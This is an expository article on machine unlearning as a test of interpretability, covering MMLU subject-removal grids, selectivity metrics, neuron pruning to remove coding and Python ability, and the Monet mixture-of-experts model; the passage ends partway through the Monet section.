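# Unlearning as a test of interpretability: what removing academic subjects and programming languages shows about a language model's internal structure

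## What a removal test can and cannot show

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. The field grew out of privacy concerns. When people withdraw their data, a company would like to remove that data's influence from a model without training a new one from scratch. Safety researchers have since applied the idea to large language models, which pick up some dangerous knowledge as they learn to predict text from huge collections of writing.

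Researchers can also use unlearning to test claims in interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do. Suppose a researcher claims that certain parts of a model hold its knowledge of biology. If the claim is right, deleting those parts should make the model worse at biology and at little else. Since 2023, researchers have run versions of this experiment on academic subjects, hazardous science and programming languages.

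The experiment needs two datasets. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Collateral damage is performance lost on the retain set. Selectivity is how much more a removal harms the target knowledge than everything else. A highly selective removal is some evidence that somebody has understood the model, but usually weaker evidence than it seems.

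### Neurons, features and experts

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, its activations. Layer after layer adds something to that list. Much of the adding happens in layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers x, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function σ, and multiplies a fixed output vector v by what comes out. A layer of n neurons therefore computes

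output = σ(w₁·x) v₁ + σ(w₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(wₙ·x) vₙ

A neuron is easy to switch off by deleting its term from the sum, but knowing what that removes is harder. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, an explainer from the AI company Anthropic, describes how a single neuron in a small language model is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated concepts, is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic.

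The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in networks small enough to understand completely. On this account, a network learns more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern of activity across several neurons. If two neurons store three concepts, for example, at least one neuron must take part in more than one concept. The concepts then interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm if they rarely appear in the same text. The sharing matters more in a removal test, because deleting a neuron removes part of every concept it helps to store.

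One response is to look for better parts than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how strongly its feature is present. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers, but training penalises the autoencoder for using them, so nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) motivates the method by noting that reverse engineering a network requires pieces that make sense in isolation, and neurons often do not. To remove a feature, a researcher sets its f to zero or clamps it, forcing it to a fixed, often negative, value whenever the feature fires.

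Another response is to build the model from separable parts from the start. A mixture-of-experts layer contains small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that computes a weight g for each expert on each token. The layer's output is again a sum, g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …, so setting one g to zero removes that expert.

A neuron, an SAE feature and an expert are all units, meaning internal parts of a model that a researcher can switch off individually. In each case the researcher deletes or changes one term in a sum, so experiments on very different models can be compared.

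### Measuring the damage with MMLU

Most of the experiments on academic subjects use MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It is a four-option multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the 15,908 questions from freely available sources, including practice papers for real exams. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, and guessing scores 25% on average.

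Headroom limits what a removal can show. It is the model's accuracy before removal minus the accuracy of guessing, and it is the most that a removal can take away without pushing the model below chance. In 2020 most models had almost none. Hendrycks and colleagues found that versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, which is the accuracy of guessing, and that the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. A model with a good average can still have little headroom in some subjects. The largest GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, so removing chemistry from it could not have shown anything.

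A 5-point drop on a single subject with only 100 questions could also easily be sampling error, because one standard error is between 4 and 5 points at the accuracies that matter here.

An MMLU score also depends on the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, not just on knowledge. The prompt contains a question, its options and the word "Answer:", and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it rates most probable. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, reports that the model with 7 billion parameters beat chance only when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. They also ran a synthetic test that required no facts, just the ability to pick the letter next to a given word. Of three model sizes, only the one with 70 billion parameters beat chance. A removal that broke only this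 ability would lower the scores in all 57 subjects to 25%, the chance level, without removing any facts. If the biology score alone falls, the loss of this ability is an unlikely explanation, which is one good reason to test many subjects at once.

### Pochinkov's proposal

Nicky Pochinkov suggested that removal tests could serve as a benchmark for interpretability in *Machine Unlearning Evaluations as Interpretability Benchmarks*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2023. He argued that interpretability had plenty of techniques but no robust way to compare them. Researchers often looked at the text that activated a feature and judged whether it formed a sensible pattern. Pochinkov pointed out that this doesn't show whether the same component also serves other tasks, or whether another component does the same job. Removing the component and measuring performance on a wide range of tasks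 gives evidence on both questions.

He rated each of the existing unlearning metrics for use on language models. The simplest is the change in accuracy on the forget and retain sets compared with the original model, which he rated good. In his own work he removed more and more of a model, plotted the losses on both sets, and reported the largest gap between the two curves. This gap is a simple measure of selectivity, but a generous one, because it is taken at the amount of removal where the method looks best.

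Pochinkov thought relearning time was also a usable measure, though somewhat compute-intensive. The researcher retrains the unlearned model on the forgotten task and records how long the skill takes to return. Pochinkov worried that a method might disable one small, critical part of the model and leave most of the machinery intact, in which case the skill should return quickly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) have since studied this problem in two-layer networks whose weights they can read directly. They distinguish methods that remove a concept from methods that only inhibit its expression.

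A third usable metric compares the unlearned model with a randomly initialised one, that is, a network of the same shape that has learned nothing. The zero retrain forgetting score is

ZRF = 1 − average of JS(unlearned model, random model) over the forget samples

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they coincide. A score near 1 means that on forget-set text the unlearned model's predictions look like those of a network that never learned anything. Pochinkov liked the metric but added that a score too close to 1 might be a bad sign. He also saw promise in comparing internal activations across the original, unlearned and random models. He doubted that the raw distance between the weights of two models would say much, cheap as it is to compute.

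Most of the measures he ruled out need a retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so he rejected accuracy relative to the retrained model, the overlap between its outputs and those of the unlearned model, and the "anamnesis index", which compares the two models' relearning times.

### Two ideals of an unlearned model

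Pochinkov distinguished two ideals for unlearning. Under the retraining ideal, the unlearned model should act exactly like a model that never saw the forget set, so retrained models define the goal even for people who cannot afford to train one. Under the other, which might be called the blank-slate ideal, the unlearned model should act like a random network on the forgotten task and like the original model on everything else.

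The blank-slate ideal and the retraining ideal differ because material on one subject also teaches some of another. A model that had never read a biology textbook would still have read chemistry, news and novels, and could rule out some implausible options in a biology exam. People can do this too. Hendrycks and colleagues report that unspecialised workers hired online scored 34.5% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25% on average. So a model that drops to exactly 25% on biology meets the blank-slate ideal but probably misses the retraining ideal. Either it has lost something other than biology, or it has acquired a mechanism that recognises biology questions and scrambles the answers. Recognising them would be easy on MMLU, because the standard prompt begins by naming the subject.

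Pochinkov thought the distinction mattered less for interpretability, except where a method trains the model directly to forget. That seems right for plain deletion, because only switching off existing neurons cannot accidentally create a new biology detector. It is less clear for clamping, which can force a feature to a negative value it would never take in normal use, and so adds a disturbance as well as removing something.

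People have continued to confuse the ideals since the post. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) recommends interpreting any unlearning claim by its guarantee and its reference baseline. A claim that the model is indistinguishable from a retrained one concerns the removal of training influence. If the only evidence is that the model no longer gives the answers, the claim concerns behaviour, and readers should assess it as such. Nearly all experiments on academic subjects are of this second kind. That is acceptable for studying where knowledge is located, provided nobody then describes the knowledge as erased.

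### A grid of subjects

Pochinkov listed metrics but did not specify a task. A concrete task emerged two months later in the comments on Stephen Casper's post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), which argued for models that lack any capability they do not need. A commenter, Gabe M, asked whether a benchmark could use fictional knowledge, such as the world of Harry Potter or Pokémon, because fiction is self-contained, whereas much other knowledge depends on physics. Casper replied that this convenience might be a flaw, because making models safer would require removing real expertise such as biotechnology, and a benchmark should show whether mathematics and physics disappear with it.

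He suggested taking n textbooks and n exams, unlearning each textbook separately, and testing every resulting model on every exam. This gives one n × n grid of scores for each strategy for recovering the lost knowledge. Gabe M proposed a simpler version that uses some or all of the 57 MMLU subjects, unlearning one and testing all the others. In a perfect grid, the score is 25% on the diagonal, where the exam matches the removed subject, and equals the original model's score in every other cell.

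Gabe M also proposed a formula for boiling the grid down to a single number. Write accuracies as fractions. Let x be the accuracy on the removed subject after removal, and for each other subject let a be the accuracy before and b the accuracy after. Then

strength = the smaller of (x − 1)/(0.25 − 1) and x/0.25

retention = the smaller of (b − 1)/(a − 1) and (b − 0.25)/(a − 0.25)

Strength equals 1 when x is exactly at chance. It falls if x is higher, since some knowledge of the subject remains, and it falls three times as steeply if x is lower, since reliably avoiding the right answer requires some information about what it is. Retention equals 1 when performance on another subject is unchanged and 0 when it has fallen to chance. The score for one removal is strength multiplied by the average retention over the other subjects, and the benchmark averages these scores over all the removals.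 Because the two are multiplied, a method that removes a subject thoroughly still scores low if it badly damages performance on the others.

### The score on real numbers

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for trying this out. The paper is mainly about WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge, but an appendix reports removing three groups of MMLU subjects from Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The method, RMU, trains the model so that its activations move away from the original model's on forget-set text and stay close to them on other text. The forget sets came from openly licensed textbooks. For each removal, the team also tested a neighbouring subject that the model should have kept: mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law, and econometrics for economics.

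When economics was removed, accuracy on it fell from 60.2% to 27.3%. This gives two candidates for strength, 0.97 and 1.09, and strength is the lower, 0.97. Accuracy on econometrics, the neighbouring subject, fell from 45.6% to 41.2%. This gives 1.08 and 0.79 for retention, which is again the lower, 0.79. The product of strength and retention is 0.76. The table shows the same calculation for all three removals, using only the neighbouring subject for retention, along with the score of an unmodified model.

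| Removed | Accuracy on it (%) | Accuracy on neighbour (%) | Strength | Retention | Score | Score of untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | 34.6 → 29.2 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | 45.6 → 41.2 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

The last column shows a flaw in the formula. An untouched model gets 0.82 for "removing" physics, well above the 0.43 for actually removing it. This happens because the formula measures strength as distance from a perfect score, and Zephyr was already far from one, having started only 13.8 points above chance in physics. Dividing the drop by the model's starting margin above chance would fix this. An untouched model would then get 0, and RMU would get 0.86 for physics.

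Averaging causes a different problem, because the proposed score uses the mean retention over all other subjects, most of which have nothing to do with law. When RMU removed law, the overall MMLU score fell from 58.6% to 54.5%. If we use these overall scores as a rough substitute for that mean, the proposed score for law rises from 0.25 to 0.85, and the average hides most of the 34-point loss in jurisprudence. The full grid is more informative than any single number computed from it, and its most useful cells are those for the subjects closest to the target.

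Li and colleagues counted the loss of jurisprudence when law was removed as imprecision, but it may be the correct result. MMLU's 57 subjects are exam categories, and several cover much the same ground. One remedy is to group the subjects more broadly. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses a division from earlier work that puts geography, culture, STEM, chemistry and business in the set to be forgotten, and health, history, law, philosophy and the social sciences in the set to be retained. This keeps most near-duplicates together, though it still separates chemistry from health.

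Gabe M attached two further conditions to the grid, and later work has mostly not met them. The unlearning method should use only MMLU's development and validation questions, about 32 per subject on average, so that it has to generalise to facts not covered by those questions. The evaluation should also preferably not rely on the model's stated answers. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could check whether the right answer is still present in the model.

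### Necessary, localised, monosemantic

Suppose that removing biology from a model sharply lowers its biology scores but leaves its other scores unchanged. Researchers have drawn three conclusions from results like this, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

The weakest claim a removal test can support is that the removed units are necessary, meaning that the model cannot answer biology questions normally without them. A fall in accuracy shows this almost by definition, but it does not show that the units store any biology, because they might only carry it from somewhere else to the output. If accuracy does not fall, the units may still have been involved, because other units may have taken over.

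A stronger conclusion is that the subject is localised, meaning that it depends on a small, identifiable set of units. The set has to be small because deleting half the network would ruin biology too. To support localisation, a small set has to account for most of the headroom, and other sets of the same size must not. A localised subject may still be inseparable from other subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes localisation, which is where the forget knowledge sits, from entanglement, which is how much structure it shares with retained knowledge. If biology depended on a hundred units that medicine also depends on, removing them would target the right place but still do a lot of collateral damage.

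The strongest conclusion, that each unit is monosemantic, is a claim about when a unit is active. A removal test instead measures which exam scores change when the unit is removed.

To illustrate the gap, suppose a toy model correctly answers 80 of 100 biology questions and 80 of 100 law questions. Each unit below supports some of those correct answers. Removing a unit turns the answers it supports into guesses, a quarter of which are correct by chance. For example, the unit for mitochondria supports 16 correct answers, so removing it leaves 12 fewer correct answers.

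| Unit responds to | Monosemantic? | Biology after removal | Law after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | Yes | 68 | 80 |
| Mitochondria and frogs | No | 62 | 80 |
| Cause | Yes | 74 | 65 |
| Mitochondria and leases | No | 68 | 71 |

A unit that responds to both mitochondria and frogs passes a removal test for biology. The two concepts are otherwise unrelated, but both belong to biology, so removing the unit does not affect law scores. A unit that responds only to "cause" is monosemantic but fails the test, because law uses the concept even more than biology does. The exam scores therefore show whether a unit's uses stay within one subject, but not how many concepts it responds to.

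The problem is worse for programming languages. Python and Ruby both have loops, functions and lists, so a model with a single clean unit for "loop" would fail any test that tried to remove Python alone. Thomas Kwa, another commenter under Casper's post, wrote that coding ability is not a list of facts but a separate category, closer to "algorithms for doing things". One would expect programming languages to share such algorithms.

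Selectivity is still some evidence about polysemantic units. If a researcher removes thousands of units and scores in law, history and mathematics all hold steady, then few of those units can have been important to those subjects. Sharing across the subject boundary must have been rare, at least among the units removed and for the concepts that the retain set covers. This matters for Monet, a mixture-of-experts design whose creators offer subject removals as part of the case that its experts are monosemantic. But the test cannot detect units shared between concepts within the removed subject, or units shared with knowledge that no exam covers, and no retain set covers everything. Tests of forgetting have gaps too. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for missing knowledge that resurfaces when questions are paraphrased or approach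 the subject indirectly.

### Controls

An informative removal test therefore needs at least four controls.

- The model must start well above chance on the target subject, because one that scores 30% on a four-option exam has only 5 points of headroom.
- The experimenter should also remove an equal number of randomly chosen units, ideally ones that are active about as often, to find out how much of the damage any removal of that size would cause.
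- The baseline should be the model as it ran immediately before the removal, with any sparse autoencoder already in place, since an autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations can lower scores by itself; a claim of erasure needs a retrained model as well.
- Somebody should try to get the knowledge back, with reworded questions, probes or brief retraining, while taking care not to teach the answers afresh, a fault that Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found in some existing recovery tests.

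## Pruning neurons to remove coding and Python

Pochinkov drew on his own experiments with ordinary language models, which were not designed to be separated into parts, when he proposed removal tests as a benchmark. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove a model's ability with code while keeping its ability with other text, and then to remove Python while keeping other programming languages. They chose code because it is a powerful skill, good datasets exist for it, and removing it carries little risk.

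Their method, selective pruning, deletes individual neurons. It involves no training, and the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

### Choosing which neurons to delete

Most neurons have an activation at or near zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treated zero as a neuron's default state, in which it passes on no information. They tried four measures of how important a neuron is to a dataset, where z is the neuron's activation on a token:

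- Frequency is the share of tokens on which z is above zero.
- Mean absolute activation is the average of |z|.
- Root mean square is the square root of the average of z².
- Standard deviation is the square root of the average of (z − m)², where m is the neuron's average activation on the dataset.

Standard deviation can give very different importance scores from the other three measures. A neuron that always outputs 5 carries no information about the text and has a standard deviation of zero, but the other measures rate it as important. The researchers mostly used mean absolute activation, which performed well most consistently.

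Each neuron then gets a score:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has a mean absolute activation of 0.3 on code and 0.05 on prose, and another has 0.9 on code and 0.6 on prose. Their scores are about 6 and 1.5, so the first neuron goes first, even though the second is more active on code. This is sensible, since deleting the second would probably hurt prose too. But the score only measures activity. A neuron can be very active on code without the model's predictions depending on it.

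The main experiments repeated a simple loop:

1. Run the model on both datasets and compute every feed-forward neuron's score. (Feed-forward neurons are the ordinary neurons described earlier.)
2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on both datasets.
4. Recompute the scores in the damaged model and repeat, until all the neurons are gone after 50 steps.

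The neuron scores are recomputed during pruning because other parts of a model can take over from a deleted part, a form of self-repair that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied in *The Hydra Effect*. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, a language model from Meta, scoring all the neurons just once worked slightly better in the early stages, by a margin close to statistical error. In later stages, the one-off scores gave odd results, with code accuracy sometimes rising as more neurons were removed.

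### Code against general text

Pochinkov and Schoots tested several sizes of OPT, Galactica (Meta's science model) and Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI). They also tested RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. The forget set was code in many languages from GitHub. The retain set was the Pile, a large mixture of text that is about 10% code, so they filtered out everything labelled as coming from GitHub. Some code remained, which probably made the two skills look slightly less separable than they are.

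Accuracy here means how often the model's top choice for the next token is correct. The models' accuracy had plenty of room to fall. For example, OPT-1.3B started at 70.5% on code and 51.3% on the Pile, while picking tokens at random would score close to zero. As a control, the researchers also deleted neurons at random.

Selective pruning hurt performance on code more than on general text in every language model tested. In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, code accuracy had fallen by about 35% of its starting value when general-text accuracy had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when general-text accuracy had fallen by 20%. The early deletions were the most selective. Code accuracy at first fell about 7% for every 1% fall in general-text accuracy, but only 3% for every 1% between those two points.

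Applied to OPT-1.3B's starting accuracies, the same percentages would give 46% on code and 49% on general text at the first point, so the model would still predict code almost as well as general text. At the second, accuracy on code would be 14%, but accuracy on general text would have dropped to 41%, a serious loss. The pattern is similar for perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. By the time perplexity on code had risen 64-fold in OPT-6.7B, perplexity on general text had doubled.

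Pochinkov and Schoots concluded that some neurons are specialised. Their evidence supports this, but it is much weaker evidence that coding is localised. If a small group of neurons did all the coding and nothing else, code accuracy would collapse early in pruning while accuracy on general text barely changed. Instead, code accuracy fell fairly continuously as more neurons were pruned, which looks more like a spectrum from neurons used mostly for code to neurons used for everything.

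Some of the apparent specialisation may not come from learning. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) applied selective pruning to another model, Mistral 7B, with targets that included code and MMLU subjects. The selected neurons partly overlapped with those selected in a model with random weights. Code and prose contain different tokens, which activate different neurons even without training. A high score therefore needs to be confirmed by the removal test.

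### Feed-forward and attention neurons

The researchers also pruned attention neurons. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an attention neuron is one of the numbers they pass along. The table gives the largest gap during the 50 steps between the fall in code accuracy and the fall in general-text accuracy.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
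| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

These gaps also seem to be in percentages of the starting accuracy, not percentage points. If they were in percentage points, OPT-1.3B's code accuracy would have had to fall from 70.5% to 11% or lower, even if its accuracy on general text had not fallen at all.

Pruning feed-forward neurons was clearly more selective in three of the four models. In the fourth, Pythia, there was no real difference. Pochinkov and Schoots describe feed-forward pruning as marginally better there too, but in the table it is marginally worse. It leads by 38.7 to 37.4 on a second measure, which ignores the 50 most common tokens and counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the model's top ten guesses.

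Deleting whole attention heads, which are groups of attention neurons, worked much worse. On the second measure, it produced a gap of only 15.1 in OPT-1.3B, compared with 37.6 for individual attention neurons and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons. Heads can still be specialised, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling five of more than a thousand heads can destroy a model's performance in mathematics while leaving its general knowledge and fluency intact. The results may differ partly because that study looked for heads that are critical to performance, whereas selective pruning ranks heads by activity. Mathematics may also depend on fewer heads than coding does. A failed removal can therefore result from a poor choice of units as easily as from a lack of specialised ones.

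### Why Python was harder to separate

Python separated less well from code in general than code did from general text, partly because of the choice of data. The Python set was a subset of the code set, and the paper mentions no step that removed Python from the code the model was supposed to retain. If Python made up a tenth of that code, a perfect removal of Python would still lower accuracy on it by about a tenth. The overlap makes the removal look more damaging than it is, but it should not affect which neurons are pruned first, because neurons that favour Python still get the highest scores.

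The other reason is that programming languages share structure. A neuron that tracks whether a bracket is still open would be about as active in JavaScript as in Python, so its score would be close to 1 and the early pruning steps would not remove it. Those steps would presumably remove neurons that respond to distinctive features of Python, such as the words "def" and "self". After that, the method can only damage Python further by deleting neurons that other languages also use.

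Code overlaps somewhat with prose because programs contain comments and licence notices in English. "License" is one of the 50 most common tokens in the researchers' Python sample. Predicting this text requires ordinary language skills, so a model should keep some accuracy on code files even after an ideal removal of coding ability.

The Python result fits the idea that programming languages share neurons, but it doesn't show what kind of sharing occurs. A neuron might respond to a single concept that all the languages use, such as a loop, or it might be polysemantic and respond to unrelated oddities of Python and Java. Both kinds of neuron would get middling scores, but smaller or more specialized units could separate the languages only in the second case. Pochinkov and Schoots found that selective pruning worked less well in smaller models, which hints that polysemanticity is part of the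 problem, since a small network has to pack more concepts into each neuron. CodeMonet, a model built from very small experts, later provided a finer test.

### The surprise about dropout

Dropout randomly sets a fraction of a network's activations to zero at each training step, to keep the network from relying too much on any one of them. OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa used a dropout rate of 10%, and Pythia used none. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to give models backup copies of their skills, making the skills harder to remove. Instead, they found that Pythia was the least separable model.

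They attribute this to dropout making neurons more specialised. They cite *Superposition and Dropout* (Pona, 2023), which found that dropout generally reduced superposition in very small networks, though not in every condition. To reconcile this with the original expectation, a commenter under the same post suggested that dropout might reduce superposition within each component and increase redundancy between components.

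Pythia is the only model family without dropout, so it provides limited evidence about dropout's effect. Its training data also differs from that of the other models. Its activation function and use of bias terms seem less important, because RoBERTa shares both yet separated better. But RoBERTa learned a different task, which could also explain its better separation.

Dropout could also explain this result, regardless of where skills are stored. Models trained with dropout are trained with some of their neurons set to zero, but Pythia was not. Deleting neurons might therefore disrupt Pythia's processing of all text, and so reduce the gap between code and other text.

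### What a zero does to later layers

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two kinds of damage that setting a neuron to zero can do, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the neuron carried. Spoofing happens when the replacement value distorts what later layers compute, either because it resembles the signal for some other input or because it is inconsistent with everything else those layers receive. A removal test is supposed to measure only deletion.

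Li and Janson separated the damage due to lost information from the damage due to spoofing by replacing a component's output with whichever constant did the least harm. Zero is also a constant, and no constant carries information about the input, so any extra damage from using zero must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences where it had to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero caused.

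Spoofing may not explain most of the damage in the coding experiments. Li and Janson replaced entire attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much larger than neurons. The choice of constant mattered less when Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced attention neurons in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly when intact and 48.0% with a random half of its attention neurons set to zero. Setting each of those neurons to its average instead gave 49.7%, and setting it to its most common value gave 51.3%, recovering about 3 of the 12 points lost with zeros.

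*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons in image networks to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average activation. Pochinkov and Schoots tried compensating for the average activation of the attention neurons they deleted, and early tests showed no benefit. But they report this for OPT-1.3B, which was already adapted to dropout. It would be useful to repeat the Pythia runs with better constants than zero. If Pythia's abilities then separated as well as OPT's, the use of zeros would mostly explain the dropout result.

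Removing a few more neurons can also make a model's performance collapse suddenly. In a separate experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots used selective pruning to make Meta's LLaMA 2 produce less toxic text. Removing 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons barely lowered its MMLU score, from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second step of the same size reduced the score to 0%, far below chance, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

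They suspected that the second step had removed neurons with very large activations. Models rescale the numbers for each token before most layers, so losing one very large value can change the relative size of everything else. If this is right, deleting those neurons could severely damage any skill, even if they stored none of it.

### Adjusting neurons and blocking answers

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove skills without deleting neurons. They had found that some neurons in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, responded strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers, so deleting these neurons to remove coding could harm arithmetic.

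Their first method, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value only when the model seems to be using the skill. It records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input signal, before the activation function, on the forget set and on the retain set. When the model runs, the method checks which set a new value v fits better. If v fits the retain set, it stays. Otherwise the method will probably replace it, with a probability that depends on how much better v fits the forget set. The replacement is

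new value = retain mean − retain SD × (v − forget mean) / forget SD

For example, suppose a neuron's values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the code mean, so it becomes −0.5, one standard deviation below the mathematics mean. The researchers applied this change to between 0.5% and 3% of neurons in their coding and mathematics tests.

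The second method, Key Space Detection, treats the activations in a feed-forward layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. It draws a box around the points that the forget set produces, extending a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean in every dimension. If a query's point falls inside the box, the system stops and replies that the query is not valid. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations contained nearly all the mathematics queries, and the box could grow to 20 before it included any coding queries.

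The team tested both methods on Gemma-2b and three Llama models, using short Python exercises and school mathematics problems. Key Space Detection usually cut performance on the target skill by more than 80%, and performance on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. The clearest figures come from Llama-3-70B, where it blocked both skills at once:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47.5% | 8.1% |
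| Python exercises | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| Python exercises with more tests | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 64.9% | 64.8% |

The team ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so the typical result may be somewhat worse.

Selective pruning, the baseline used by Li, Sun and Weng, removed mathematics while keeping coding. It failed badly at removing coding while keeping mathematics. The model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons, which would be 50 in a model with half a million. Li, Sun and Weng thought this was probably because coding and mathematics share neurons. Sharing would explain why mathematics suffered, but not so easily why the model stopped producing sensible text. The LLaMA 2 collapse suggests that the method may instead have happened to delete a few neurons that the whole model needs.

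Key Space Detection separates the two skills better than pruning when judged only by which questions the model answers, but it is much weaker evidence about where the skills are stored. It leaves every weight unchanged and works like a filter that detects a certain kind of query. The two test sets also differ in format and wording, so the filter may be detecting those differences rather than a skill. The MMLU score supports this doubt, because the test includes several mathematics subjects and a model that had really lost school mathematics would probably lose more than 0.1 points overall. The team also did not try to separate Python from other programming languages, which was the harder problem for Pochinkov and Schoots.

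Neuron Adjust reveals more about a model's internal structure, because the model still has to answer with its altered neurons. The team used it on Llama-3-8B to remove reading comprehension in each of seven human languages separately. It worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly damaged at least one other language. The team took this as a sign that the model uses some of the same neuron values for several languages.

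## Removing fourteen subject areas from Monet and from three comparison models

Selective pruning and Neuron Adjust look for neurons to switch off in an ordinary model. Another option is to train a model whose parts are small and specialised from the start. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built one with 262,144 experts in every layer. They divided MMLU into 14 subject areas, deleted the experts for one area at a time, and retested the model on all 14. The results form the kind of grid that Casper and Gabe M had proposed.

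### Building 262,144 experts from 1,024 halves

Most mixture-of-experts models have a small number of large experts, so each expert handles many unrelated topics. With far more experts, each could cover fewer topics, but storing them all takes too much memory. Park and colleagues estimate that an earlier design, PEER, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer to store a million tiny experts separately.

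Monet stores half-experts instead. Each layer has two sets of 512 halves, and any half from the first set can join any half from the second, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible experts. In the simpler "horizontal" version, one half reads the input and the other writes the output:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

The weights Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to half i of the first set, and Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to half j of the second. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each expert has 16 neurons.

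The "vertical" version scored better on most benchmarks. It splits each expert side by side, so that the left half i and the right half j each own 8 neurons and each write half of the output. Leaving out the constants,

first half of output = Aᵢ σ(Uᵢx) + Bᵢ σ(Wⱼx)

second half of output = Cⱼ σ(Uᵢx) + Dⱼ σ(Wⱼx)

The subject removals seem to use the vertical version of Monet, because the model's average score before any removal was 35.2%, the same as that version's MMLU score. The horizontal version scored 33.8%.

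For each token, a router gives a weight to every half, and most of these weights are zero. An expert's weight is the product of its two halves' weights. If left half 7 gets 0.6 and right half 30 gets 0.5, expert (7, 30) gets 0.3. The router therefore needs only 1,024 weights to control 262,144 experts, but it can't switch them on independently. If it gives nonzero weights to left halves 7 and 9 and right halves 30 and 41, it switches on all four combinations. Monet eases this restriction by running several routing heads in parallel (eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model) and adding up their results.

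Very few experts are active at once. In the example phrase "City and County of San Francisco" on the page for the published code, dmis-lab's *Monet* (2024), the number of experts that receive a total weight above 0.01 ranges from 11 on the token "of" to 102 on "County".

### The pressure to specialise

Training minimises the usual next-token prediction error plus two penalties, each multiplied by 0.001. One of these, the uniformity penalty, grows when the router uses some halves much more than others. Without it, the model might learn to rely on a few halves and rarely use the rest.

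The ambiguity penalty grows when the router hesitates over a single token. For each routing head it is

½ (1 − largest weight among left halves) + ½ (1 − largest weight among right halves)

averaged over the heads. With largest weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.45. It would be zero if the router always put all its weight on one expert.

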